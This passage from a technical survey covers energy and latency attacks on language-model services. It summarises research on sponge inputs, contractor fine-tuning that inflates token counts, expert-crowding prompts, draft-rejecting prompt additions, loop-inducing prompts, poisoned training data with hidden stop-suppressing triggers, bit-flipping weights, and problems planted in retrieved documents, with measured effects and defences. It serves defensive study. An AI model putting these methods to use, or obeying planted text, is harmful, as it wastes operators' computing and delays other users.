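Shumailov and colleagues then ran the search against Microsoft's Azure translation service, using 50-character inputs and no knowledge of the system. All four runs found much slower inputs. Response times rose from an average of 1 ms for ordinary text to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase probably overstates the extra computation. An ordinary 15-character input took 56 ms on the researchers' own GPU, so a 1 ms response from Azure may have come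 from a cache. The researchers also suspected caching, because strings that had been slow seemed to become fast later in the search. Their experiments took about 200,000 queries. They reported the problem to Microsoft.

The sponge study also included image models, where every input has the same dimensions. The researchers searched for images that produce fewer zeros inside the network, because some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. These images raised the energy use of a simulated chip by only 1–3%, and the difference on a GPU was too small to measure reliably. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, treats reducing the number of zeros as a general way to add operations.

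As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs use before deployment, then setting a cut-off above that level. A request that reached the cut-off would get an error message. This limits the time or energy each request can use, which a limit on the number of requests doesn't do. An output cap similarly limits the number of tokens each request can generate.

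The tokenisation effect still applies to current models, and so does the finding that longer output adds the most time. The specific multiples don't apply, because the researchers tested small translation models that handled one request at a time, with very short inputs. Current services usually count tokens for billing and limits, so an operator can see the extra tokens in a request. The saving from skipped zeros doesn't matter for a dense language model on an ordinary GPU, because the GPU doesn't skip them.

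### Writing the same text in more tokens

A tokenizer splits a given text in only one way, but many token sequences decode to the same text. In the example above, a model could write "the" as one token, as "th" and "e", or as three single letters, which would take one, two or three decode steps respectively. Models rarely write the longer versions, because they learned from text split in the tokenizer's standard way.

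Wang and colleagues trained models to prefer the longer tokenizations. In their attack, a contractor fine-tunes a model for another company without changing the tokenizer. The model then uses extra tokens for every user, even when the prompts are ordinary.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to split text as finely as possible produced 4.11 times as many tokens, but average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.9% to 72.4%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 58.0%, a drop that a customer would probably notice. FragToken splits text less aggressively. It trains the model on the model's own earlier answers and keeps fragments that match steps in the tokenizer's merging process, so the word pieces remain familiar to the model. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it produced 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens for the same text. Three of the models lost less than two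 percentage points of accuracy, and the fourth improved.

On 50 ordinary instructions, the modified Llama generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, although its visible answers were 10% shorter than before. Changing the sampling settings or storing the weights less precisely made almost no difference. A strong penalty on repeated tokens reduced the inflation to 1.55 times, but cut accuracy to about 52% and damaged the unmodified model almost as badly.

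The five detection methods that Wang and colleagues tried flagged 18% of FragToken's requests and responses, compared with 22% for the original model. The methods rely on signs such as strange prompts and repetitive output, and FragToken causes neither. An operator can check more directly by running the finished text through the tokenizer again and comparing the number of tokens with the number the model generated. The ratio was 1.00 for the unmodified models, so an average of 2 would stand out.

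When FragToken is combined with an attack that lengthens the visible answer, the two increases in token count multiply. Given a plain request for more detail, the original Llama generated 887 tokens and the modified one generated 2,020. An output cap limits the total number of tokens, but the modified model fits less than half as much text under the same cap.

### Crowded experts

Some services take longer to process some texts than others with the same number of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. Operators often spread the experts over several GPUs. All the GPUs have to finish a layer before the next one can start, so the busiest GPU determines how long the layer takes. *From Score Distributions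 to Balance* (2025) found that latency rises almost in proportion to that GPU's load.

Developers train routers to spread tokens evenly, but ordinary text still creates some imbalance. *CRAFT* (2026) attributes this to word frequencies, since a few tokens are extremely common and the experts that process them get more work. *GEM* (2026) adds that the text a model processes in use differs from its training text.

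Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, found that highly repetitive prompts create a much stronger imbalance. Repeated tokens have nearly identical vectors, so the router keeps choosing the same experts. If each token uses $k$ experts and each of $G$ GPUs holds $e$ of them, the busiest GPU can get at most

$$\frac{\min(k, e)}{k/G}$$

times its fair share of the work. For Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, the maximum on eight GPUs is $1/(2/8) = 4$. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs it is 8.

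The measured delays were smaller. The table shows how much the time to first token increased when repetitive prompts made up half or all of a batch.

| Model | Experts used per token | GPUs | Half the batch | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 8 | 1.61 times | 2.48 times |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 of 16 | 8 | 1.50 times | 1.91 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 8 | 1.07 times | 1.22 times |
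| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 8 | 1.12 times | 1.22 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 32 | 1.53 times | 2.15 times |

Across all 13 models on eight GPUs, a fully repetitive batch raised the time to first token by 20% to 148%. The increase stays below the maximum partly because the most-used experts often sit on different GPUs, and an outsider can't choose which experts the router selects. The imbalance also doesn't affect the time spent on attention and other parts of the model. Spreading a model over more GPUs makes the problem worse, since each GPU then holds fewer experts and more GPUs wait for the busiest one. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes a later attack that targets experts on the same GPU.

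The effect mainly concerns prefill. In decode, *UltraEP* (2026) found, the time for memory reads largely hides the uneven arithmetic.

Huang and colleagues also sent repetitive and normal prompts of 20,000 tokens to commercial services, at a low rate to avoid disrupting them. Across the eight models tested, the average time to first token was 1.9 to 7 times as long for the repetitive prompts. Expert imbalance probably doesn't explain all of this, because Mixtral took 4.9 times as long and the theoretical maximum for its expert layers is 4. Outsiders can't see how a service screens, queues or caches requests, and any of these could have added to the difference.

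Several measures reduce the imbalance. Operators can periodically move experts between GPUs according to recent load, but the load can change faster than the placement, and *UltraEP* found that rebalancing on old data can make the imbalance worse. Huang and colleagues simulated placing the experts that attract repetitive text on separate GPUs. A measure of crowding fell by 37% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs, but no placement helped Llama-4-Scout, which sends each token to only one expert. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) moves excess tokens and the expert weights they need to idle GPUs during the computation, which made GPT-OSS-120B about 1.9 times as fast. Operators can also use fewer GPUs per copy of the model, but this is somewhat less efficient.

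### Rejected drafts

Speculative decoding saves time when the next few tokens are easy to predict. A small, fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them in one pass. It keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. Since decode is usually memory-bound, checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one.

The saving depends heavily on how often the full model accepts a proposal. If it accepts each one with probability $a$ and the drafter proposes five, the average number of tokens per pass is

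$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4 + a^5$$

With $a = 0.8$ this comes to 3.7 tokens, and with $a = 0.4$ to 1.7. Every pass produces at least one token, so the worst case is only slightly slower than ordinary decoding, by the time spent drafting.

Acceptance varies even without an attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that it differed markedly between datasets, requests and positions in the same output. Drafting can still work well on text with many plausible continuations. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026), chat had the least certain next tokens of four kinds of task but the highest acceptance rate.

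Three studies in 2026 looked for short additions to a prompt that make the full model reject more proposals. All three needed access to the full model's weights. In *Mistletoe*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested five drafting methods on Vicuna, an older open-weight model, and reported that the speed-up fell by about half. Tokens per pass fell by only 27–29%. This is probably the better measure of the attack's effect, because in one test without an attack, drafting appeared to make the model 3.26 times as fast while producing only 2.48 tokens per pass, which drafting alone can't do.

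Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, tested newer Qwen2.5 models. On mathematics problems, their adversarial addition to the prompt raised the average time per answer by 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. The same addition raised the time by 30% on news summaries and by 142% on code. They attribute the large effect on code to its predictability, because drafting normally works well on code and its failure therefore causes a larger slowdown. But generation speed fell by only 31% on code, compared with 36% on mathematics. Multiplying speed by time suggests that the code answers also became about 1.7 times as long, and that this added more delay than the rejected drafts did.

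In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) tested seven speculative decoding methods on Vicuna with additions planted in a document, as if by its author. Their stronger attack reduced the speed-up by an average of 12% on code, 18% on mathematics and 37% on news summaries. In the worst case, the number of tokens per pass fell from 5.68 to 1.77, so the full model needed 3.2 times as many passes for the same number of tokens. With random sampling, a few attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding.

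The studies disagree about whether such an attack can leave the answers intact. Jones and colleagues found that the slowdown came mostly from changing what the full model wrote. On mathematics, a penalty for changing its output restored most of the accuracy but removed 66–95% of the reduction in tokens per pass in all but one set-up. When they tried the objectives of the two earlier attacks in their own set-up, tokens per pass fell only from 3.70 to 3.56 and 3.42. An attack that visibly spoils the answer is easier to notice, though someone who only wants to waste computing time may not care.

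None of these tests used the large batches of a busy service. In a large batch, the GPU has less spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts, so speculative decoding saves less time even without an attack. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3, a popular method, made Llama-3.1-8B 1.93 times as fast on mathematics with one request at a time but only 1.14 times as fast with 16. In *AgentSpec* (2026), speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. An attack can therefore remove less of the speedup on a busy server, but checking rejected drafts then uses arithmetic capacity that other requests need. Jones and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

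An operator can monitor the number of tokens per pass and switch to ordinary decoding when it gets too low. This doesn't restore the lost speed-up, but it stops wasted drafting from adding to the delay. Changing the drafter is less reliable, because the additions from the stronger *Speedbumps* attack often worked on other drafters. The same additions transferred poorly to a different full model, even within the Vicuna family, so services that keep their model weights secret are harder targets.

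### Missed prefix caches

Prefix caching can make a much larger difference than expert imbalance or rejected drafts. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. Later text never changes earlier keys and values, so the service can store them for the shared opening and skip most of the prefill next time. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), vLLM, a widely used serving program, divides the prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, computes a short fingerprint for each, and looks for matching blocks in the cache. When memory fills up, it discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest.

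A change near the start of the prompt alters the context of everything after it, so the service has to process nearly the whole prompt again. The same change near the end affects only the last few blocks. The operation counts for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 give an idea of the difference when all but the last 100 tokens are in the cache:

| Prompt length | Opening in the cache | Opening changed | Ratio |
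|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005 s | 0.19 s | 36 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.009 s | 4.3 s | 490 |

These are minimum prefill times, with the cache already in GPU memory. Users see a proportionally smaller difference because network travel and queueing add to both times. In tests of commercial services, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching the standing instructions reduced the time to first token by 6% to 31%, depending on the model, and the price by 41% to 79%.

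A prompt with a changed opening is at most as slow as it would be on a service without a cache, but the slowdown matters if the operator bought only enough hardware for the usual share of cached prompts. In the production records of *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), most requests reused either nearly all of their input or almost none of it, so the average hit rate is a poor predictor of how much any one request will reuse.

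Identical text can also miss the cache. *TraceLab* (2026) examined sessions with the coding agents Claude and Codex, where each step resends the earlier conversation. Misses began after a session had been idle for more than five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. The services had already received about 81% of the tokens they processed afresh. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) found that length also mattered on one commercial service, where prompt openings of about 2,000 tokens were in the cache for only 83% of 30 repeat calls, but openings of 4,096 tokens or more were there every time.

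Application developers can avoid many cache misses by putting fixed instructions first and anything that changes, such as the date or the user's name, last. Operators can keep caches for longer, but this takes up memory that running requests could use. Neither measure helps with a long document that the service has never seen, which always needs a full prefill.

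## Experiments that make models write longer outputs

An operator can count the tokens in a prompt and reject one that is too long before the GPU does any work. Output is harder to control because its length is unknown until the model finishes, and a prompt of a few words can produce a reply of thousands. Generating the output also takes most of the time. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the input and output lengths of four open models separately, from 1 to 1,024 tokens. Longer inputs barely changed the time or energy used, while longer outputs increased both almost in proportion.

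### How the stop token sets the length

At each decode step, the model assigns a probability to the stop token, and the response ends when the service samples that token. In the simplest case, this probability is the same value $p$ at every step, and the mean response length is $1/p$ tokens, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Lowering $p$ from 1/500 to 1/5,000 raises the mean from 500 tokens to 5,000. This is a small change in the model's predictions, since the combined probability of all other tokens rises only from 99.8% to 99.98%.

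An output cap of $M$ tokens reduces the mean to

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}$$

| Output cap | Mean length at 1/500 | Mean length at 1/5,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 436 | 926 | 2.1 times |
| 4,096 | 500 | 2,796 | 5.6 times |
| 16,384 | 500 | 4,811 | 9.6 times |
| None | 500 | 5,000 | 10 times |

The same change in the model can therefore look like a twofold or a tenfold amplification, depending on the cap that the experimenters chose.

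In real models, the stop probability varies from step to step, from close to zero in the middle of a sentence to high once an answer is complete. According to *LingoLoop Attack*, a 2025 paper on models that process images, it also depends strongly on the part of speech of the preceding token. A single step with a stop probability of 50% ends half the responses that reach it, so an attacker has to keep the probability low at every step.

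Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, proved a lower bound on mean output length. Suppose that after a certain opening phrase, the stop probability never exceeds $p$ and the cap leaves room for another $1/p$ tokens. The mean length is then at least $1/(2p)$ times the probability that the model writes the phrase. For example, if $p$ is 1/5,000 and the model has an 80% chance of writing the phrase, the mean length is at least 2,000 tokens.

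### Why repetition reinforces itself

A model can also fail to produce its stop token because it gets stuck repeating itself. A language model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own output. If a phrase has appeared twice, attention can match the current position with the earlier ones and raise the probability of the token that followed them. Each repetition adds another match. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) compares this to an infinite loop in a program and reports that these loops cause unexpectedly long delays in mainstream models.

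Li and colleagues measured the effect using entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows with its uncertainty. They repeated a phrase in the input and let the model generate 50 tokens. With more than three repetitions, the entropy soon fell below 0.05, so a single token had at least 99% of the probability.

A loop is hard to leave once each token is almost certain to follow the pattern. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a 90% chance of following the pattern, the whole phrase repeats with a probability of 35%. At 99.9% per token, it repeats with a probability of 99%, and the remaining 0.1% at each step covers the stop token and every other token in the vocabulary. A loop also never reaches the end of an answer, where the stop token would normally become likely.

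Chat models are more resistant. They use a template of markers to separate the user's text from the model's. Li and colleagues found that even 50 repetitions in the user's part hardly changed the entropy, while a few repetitions in the model's part brought it close to zero. An attacker who controls only the prompt therefore has to get the model to write the repeated phrase itself.

### Early attacks on translation and captioning

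The first attacks of this kind after sponge examples targeted small, specialised models. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes NMTSloth, a 2022 method that looked for the smallest change to a sentence that would delay the stop token. Changing one character or token made three public translation systems take between 1.9 and 33 times as long on a CPU. The usual output caps allowed such long outputs. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had caps between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

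NICGSlowDown used barely visible changes to photographs to make captioning models take up to 5.8 times as long. A similar attack made speech recognition models take up to 40 times as long.

LLMEffiChecker applied NMTSloth's method to larger language models. Later tests gave mixed results. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* that LLMEffiChecker hardly lengthened the output of most fine-tuned models, and suggested that newer models cope better with typing errors. Li and colleagues used only its strongest variant, which changes whole words, and made 12 chat models produce outputs 2.3 to 6.5 times their usual length.

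### Suppressing the stop token

Dong and colleagues' own method, Engorgio, requires the model's weights to calculate how a small change to the input would alter the stop token's probability. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the method starts with weighted mixtures of tokens, adjusts the proportions step by step, and ends with an ordinary token sequence. It lowers the stop token's probability at all positions together, because nobody can predict where the response would otherwise have ended. It also favours sequences to which the model assigns high probability, which makes the output follow more reliably from the input.

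The tests covered 13 models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the optimised inputs were 32 tokens long. Six were base models, trained only to continue text. In the main tests, 84% to 100% of their responses ran to the length cap. The other seven had further training to follow instructions, and 60% to 100% of their responses reached the cap. The largest increase was for a model called Samantha, whose average length, including the input, rose from 314 to 3,952 tokens with a cap of 4,096. Simply asking Samantha for a longer answer reduced the average to 173 tokens.

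These results depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the service picks less likely tokens. With StableLM, 98% of responses reached the cap at a temperature of 0.1, but only 33% did at 0.7. Most responses were either very long or very short, since the model sometimes replied only that it hadn't understood. Putting an ordinary request for a long answer before the optimised text raised the share of responses that reached the cap at 0.7 to 83%.

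Later tests found much smaller effects. On Llama-3.1-8B in chat form, Li and colleagues measured outputs of 396 tokens with Engorgio and 353 without it. They suggest Engorgio suits plain text completion better than chat templates, and it did work better in their completion tests. But Dong and colleagues had included templates for their fine-tuned models, so the low temperature may explain part of the difference. Miao and colleagues tested Engorgio on three reasoning models, which can also produce long hidden reasoning, and found increases of 1.2 to 3.6 times. No average exceeded 5,000 tokens, so their cap of 16,384 doesn't explain why the increases were small.

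Engorgio's inputs look like random words, so an operator could try to filter them by perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 69 is equivalent to choosing among 69 equally likely tokens. In Li and colleagues' measurements, ordinary prompts averaged 69 and Engorgio's averaged 6,728. Despite this gap, Dong and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to stop their Engorgio inputs would also reject 4% to 19% of legitimate queries, depending on the model. Nine tenths of those legitimate queries were translations from English into other languages. Their perplexity would probably be lower under a newer model trained on more languages, which should reduce false alarms.

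### Forcing a loop

The influence of a short input fades as the output grows. After 4,000 output tokens, a 32-token input makes up less than 1% of the context. *LoopLLM* avoids this problem by starting a loop that the model's own output sustains. The method also uses the model's weights to optimise a short addition to the prompt, but it raises the probability of a repeated token or phrase instead of lowering the probability of the stop token.

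Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 chat models with output caps from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B with a cap of 4,096, the average output rose from 353 to 3,892 tokens. The roofline formula gives a minimum decode time on an H100 of 1.7 seconds for the ordinary reply and about 19 seconds for the lengthened one. The method worked less well on two smaller models, which averaged 712 and 836 tokens under a cap of 1,024.

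Li and colleagues ran each input 16 times and counted it as successful if at least three responses reached the cap. At a success rate of 90%, far fewer than 90% of responses may have reached it. The average lengths are a better guide, and on most models they were close to the cap.

*Never Stop Speaking* (2026) also found that suppressing the stop token isn't enough by itself. Its attack on two models that take in and produce speech succeeded in 87% and 84% of cases. Besides suppressing the stop token, the attack controlled the output's length, choice of tokens and meaning. A version that only lowered the stop token's score succeeded less often and produced shorter outputs.

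Loops are easier to recognise than ordinary long answers. Li and colleagues tested a rule that ends a response when the same token appears too many times in a row. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of single-token loops from 93% to 14%, but the success rate of loops that repeat a five-token phrase fell only from 79% to 76%.

Miao and colleagues included a broader rule in a simulated service. It flags an output if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats, or if the text compresses to less than a tenth of its size. A phrase of five different tokens repeated 20 times contains 97 four-token sequences, but only five distinct ones, so this rule would flag it. An account with three flagged outputs was banned for ten minutes. The ban limits an attacker's later requests, but to cut a loop short, the service has to run the check while the model is still generating.

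Another option is to stop when the entropy stays very low. Li and colleagues measured average entropies of 0.08 and 0.15 for the two kinds of loop, compared with 0.28 for ordinary output. For Llama, with a vocabulary of about 128,000, tracking entropy takes fewer than a million operations per token, compared with 16 billion for the decode step, although Li and colleagues warn that the computation is substantial. False alarms seem a more serious problem, because code, tables and copied passages are also highly predictable.

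A repetition penalty acts earlier by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A strong penalty can damage ordinary answers, as it did in the FragToken experiments. Miao and colleagues ran their main tests with the penalty off, so their results don't show how much a mild one would help.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker without the target's weights can optimise an input on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. This often succeeds when the two models are closely related. In Dong and colleagues' tests, inputs made for Vicuna drove 96% of Koala's responses to the length cap. Both models derive from LLaMA-7B, but inputs made for LLaMA-7B itself drove only 21% of Koala's responses to the cap.

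Li and colleagues optimised inputs jointly on two sizes of Llama 3, then sent them to two commercial models with output capped at 2,048 tokens. The average output rose from 341 to 927 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and from 437 to 894 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. About a third of DeepSeek-V3's responses and slightly more than a quarter of Gemini's reached the cap, if the rest were their usual length.

*ThinkTrap* (2025) reports weaker transfer than *LoopLLM*. Inputs made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were largely ineffective on four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and a Kimi model. *LoopLLM*'s inputs may transfer better because many models tend to continue a repetition. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows how current flagship models respond.

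Longer outputs also don't necessarily delay other users much. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which requests using *LoopLLM* raised other users' time to first token by only about 3–5.7% under continuous batching.

### Images that cause long descriptions

Models that accept images convert a picture into vectors, which the language part of the model uses as context. Pixel values can change in very small steps, so an image is easier to optimise than a sentence, and people may not notice the changes. A method called verbose images makes such changes to delay the stop token. Gu and colleagues report that across four models it increased average output length 7.9-fold on one image collection and 8.6-fold on another. Latency on the first collection increased about 2 to 24 times, depending on the model.

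The *LingoLoop Attack* experiments repeated the test with the model InstructBLIP and added a comparison with random noise:

| Image | Output tokens | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 4.9 s | 429 J |
| With random noise | 86 | 5.0 s | 426 J |
| Verbose image | 332 | 17.8 s | 1,242 J |

Noise did not change the output length, so the longer output came from the optimisation rather than from merely disturbing the picture. The number of tokens rose by a factor of 3.9, but energy rose by a factor of only 2.9.

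Verbose images also work on models other than the one they were made for, but less well, according to *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024). Gu and colleagues also describe VLMInferSlow, which uses only queries to the target model and made outputs up to 2.3 times as long.

For video, the same survey reports that tokens increased more than 205 times, while latency increased more than 15 times. Much of the difference is probably due to video processing, which takes the same time regardless of the answer's length. The increase in tokens can therefore greatly overstate the increase in latency when the ordinary answer is only a few words long.

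### Searching with queries alone

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a benchmark for attackers who can send prompts, read the replies and know how the model splits text into tokens, but have no access to the weights. Its two main measures are the over-generation factor, which is the number of output tokens divided by the model's context window, and the stall rate, which is the share of responses that reach the length cap without a stop token.

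One of the two attackers is an evolutionary search like the one used to find sponge examples. It uses inputs of three to seven English words and selects those that produce the longest outputs. The output cap was four times the context window, so no over-generation factor could exceed 4. The table gives the average factor for each kind of input.

| Input | Phi-3-mini | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
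|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Random short inputs | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Explicit requests for endless text | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Evolutionary search | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The search clearly worked on Phi-3-mini, but on the other two models it did about as well as random words. For those two, much of the extra length seems to come from giving the model a meaningless fragment to continue, with no clear task to finish.

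The other attacker, RL-GOAL, is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write inputs that produce a chosen output length. Manu and colleagues trained it against Llama-2-7B and tested it on four models with a cap of 16,384 tokens. On Llama-2-7B, the average output rose from 1,477 to 8,342 tokens, the time from 40 to 289 seconds, and the stall rate from 0.2% to 29%. Phi-3-mini stalled in 46% of trials. Llama-2-13B-Chat never stalled, although its output rose from 369 to 2,055 tokens.

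A factor above 1 means the model kept generating text beyond its context window, which is 4,096 tokens for Phi-3-mini. A service that enforces this limit would end the response there, so the share of responses that reach the limit is more relevant to it. RL-GOAL raised that share from 16% to 79% for Phi-3-mini. Manu and colleagues caution that they tested only fairly small open models, and that stop sequences, repetition penalties and the filters of commercial services could change the results.

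*BenchOverflow* (2026) studies requests in ordinary language that lead to very long answers and can be written without any search. A filter for abnormal inputs has nothing unusual to detect in them, and an honest user might well send the same requests.

An attacker can also plant text in documents that a model retrieves before answering. Gu and colleagues describe one such attack, RA-ICA, which raised token use by up to 13.1 times while the answers stayed correct. The attack works only if the retrieval system selects the planted document.

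### Poisoned training data and altered weights

A model learns when to stop from the ends of its training examples. Dong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes cut these examples to a fixed length, such as 512 tokens for Alpaca, which may bias the model towards short answers. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can instead bias it towards longer answers.

*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 study that Gu and colleagues summarise, added training examples that taught the model never to produce a stop token when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The attack succeeded every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and it survived later safety training based on human feedback. It needs far more access than an optimised prompt, but it is more reliable and lasts as long as the company uses the model.

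Gu and colleagues also describe BitHydra, which changes individual bits of the stored weights. Changing one to four bits made models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters write until an external limit stopped them, whatever the prompt. Changing bits in memory this way requires physical access to the machine or a program running on the same hardware, so this is a much less likely threat to most services.

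Input filters do little to stop either attack, because BitHydra works with ordinary prompts and the trigger alone can set off a poisoned model. Removing the behaviour may require expensive retraining. An output cap still works, because the serving software enforces it outside the model.

### How much of each factor comes from the cap

No attack can produce more tokens than the cap, so the largest possible amplification factor is the cap divided by the ordinary output length. The next table compares this limit with the measured factor. The last row shows Miao and colleagues' test of Engorgio on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using school mathematics problems.

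| Attack | Model | Ordinary tokens | Cap | Largest possible factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | LLaMA-2-7B | 819 | 1,024 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Engorgio | Samantha | 232 | 1,024 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Engorgio | Samantha | 314 | 4,096 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| *LoopLLM* | Llama-3.1-8B | 353 | 4,096 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| *LoopLLM* | Llama-2-13B | 298 | 8,192 | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| RL-GOAL | Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 16,384 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
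| RL-GOAL | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 369 | 16,384 | 44 | 5.6 |
| Engorgio | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 424 | 16,384 | 39 | 1.3 |

In the first five rows, the cap almost completely determines the result. Samantha's factor tripled when the cap rose from 1,024 to 4,096, although the attack was only slightly more successful. If a share $q$ of responses run to the cap $M$ and the rest have the ordinary length $n_0$, the average length is $qM + (1-q)n_0$, which keeps growing with the cap. Gu and colleagues also attribute such factors as much to the service's settings as to the attack. Li and colleagues mostly used short caps because they had limited computing resources, so their factors could be too low for services that allow longer answers. With the 32,768-token cap from MLPerf's reasoning task, the largest possible factor for Llama-3.1-8B would be 93, provided the loop lasted that long.

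Unlike the others, the models in the last two rows usually stopped long before the cap, so their measured factors show how well they resisted the attack.

A lower cap on output length always reduces the worst case, but it also cuts off some ordinary responses. Under the constant-probability model, a cap of $k$ times the mean length truncates about $e^{-k}$ of them, which is 14% at twice the mean, 1.8% at four times and 0.03% at eight times. The ratio is about eight in MLPerf's medical summarization task, which has a cap of 10,240 tokens and an average output of 1,250. Real lengths vary more widely than the model assumes, because the same service handles both quick questions and long reports, so a cap based on the overall average would cut off more responses than these figures suggest.

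Instructions to be brief are an unreliable defense because, as Gu and colleagues note, a model may ignore them and a malicious user may remove them. Miao and colleagues tested two such instructions, and a system that ends excessive outputs early, against an older attack that makes models repeat a phrase. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the average output fell from 1,159 tokens to between 858 and 1,052, reductions well within the statistical uncertainty. Accuracy fell from 97% to between 89% and 92%.

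Operators can also limit accounts rather than single responses. Miao and colleagues simulated a service that blocked an account for ten minutes after three consecutive outputs of more than 5,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues object that programmers working on large codebases regularly need very long outputs, and that an attacker can mix in normal requests or use several accounts.

An output cap is easiest to choose when the task itself limits the length. A translation is rarely much longer than the original, so a translation service could set the cap for each request from the length of its input. Such a cap would have limited NMTSloth far more than a fixed cap of 500 tokens. For a hard mathematics problem, the operator has to choose a cap without knowing how many tokens the solution will take.

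## Experiments on reasoning models and agents

An output cap is hardest to set when the model determines how much work a request takes. A reasoning model writes reasoning tokens until it reaches an answer. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote an average of 160 reasoning tokens for questions about a short Wikipedia passage and 20,588 for a Sudoku puzzle. A cap high enough for the Sudoku would let a question about the passage use about 130 times its usual number of reasoning tokens.

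Agents widen the range further. An agent is a program in which a model calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results and chooses the next step until the task is done. If each step has an output cap of $M$ tokens, an agent that takes $n$ steps can generate up to $nM$ tokens, and nothing in the model fixes $n$.

### How agent steps add up

At each step, the agent program normally sends the model the whole history again. Suppose the context starts with $c$ tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds $a$ tokens of model output and tool results. Over $n$ steps, the model receives

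$$nc + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $c = 10{,}000$ and $a = 1{,}000$, the totals are:

| Steps | Input tokens in total | Tokens that need prefill with a perfect prefix cache |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60,000 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 390,000 | 29,000 |
| 50 | 1,725,000 | 59,000 |

An agent run with ten times as many steps uses 29 times as many input tokens. A prefix cache removes most of the repeated prefill if the service keeps the cache between steps.

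*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, an agent program that users extend with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that often come from strangers. The prompt for every call includes the instructions of every enabled skill, even if the agent doesn't use it. Tool inputs and results also stay in the history. If a tool returns 5,000 tokens at the third of 50 steps, the model receives them again in each of the remaining 47, which adds 235,000 input tokens.

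### Side problems in retrieved text

OverThink, an attack that Kumar and colleagues released in February 2025 and extended in 2026, exploits models that set the length of their own reasoning. The attacker plants a time-consuming problem in a web page or document. When someone asks a question and the application retrieves that page, the model solves the planted problem in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question. The attacker must be able to edit something the application will read and send queries to the target model or a similar one, but doesn't need access to the weights.

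Problems that people find hard are not always the best choice. Kumar and colleagues compared the number of reasoning tokens that o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used on several kinds of problem:

| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 14,932 |
| ARC visual puzzles | 11,200 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench trick questions | 2,030 |
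| Quantum problems | 1,464 |

A Markov decision process describes choices that lead from one state to another and bring rewards, and working out the value of each state takes many small calculations. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when they can check each small step and go back after a mistake, and that they stop exploring sooner when they can't tell whether a step is right. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

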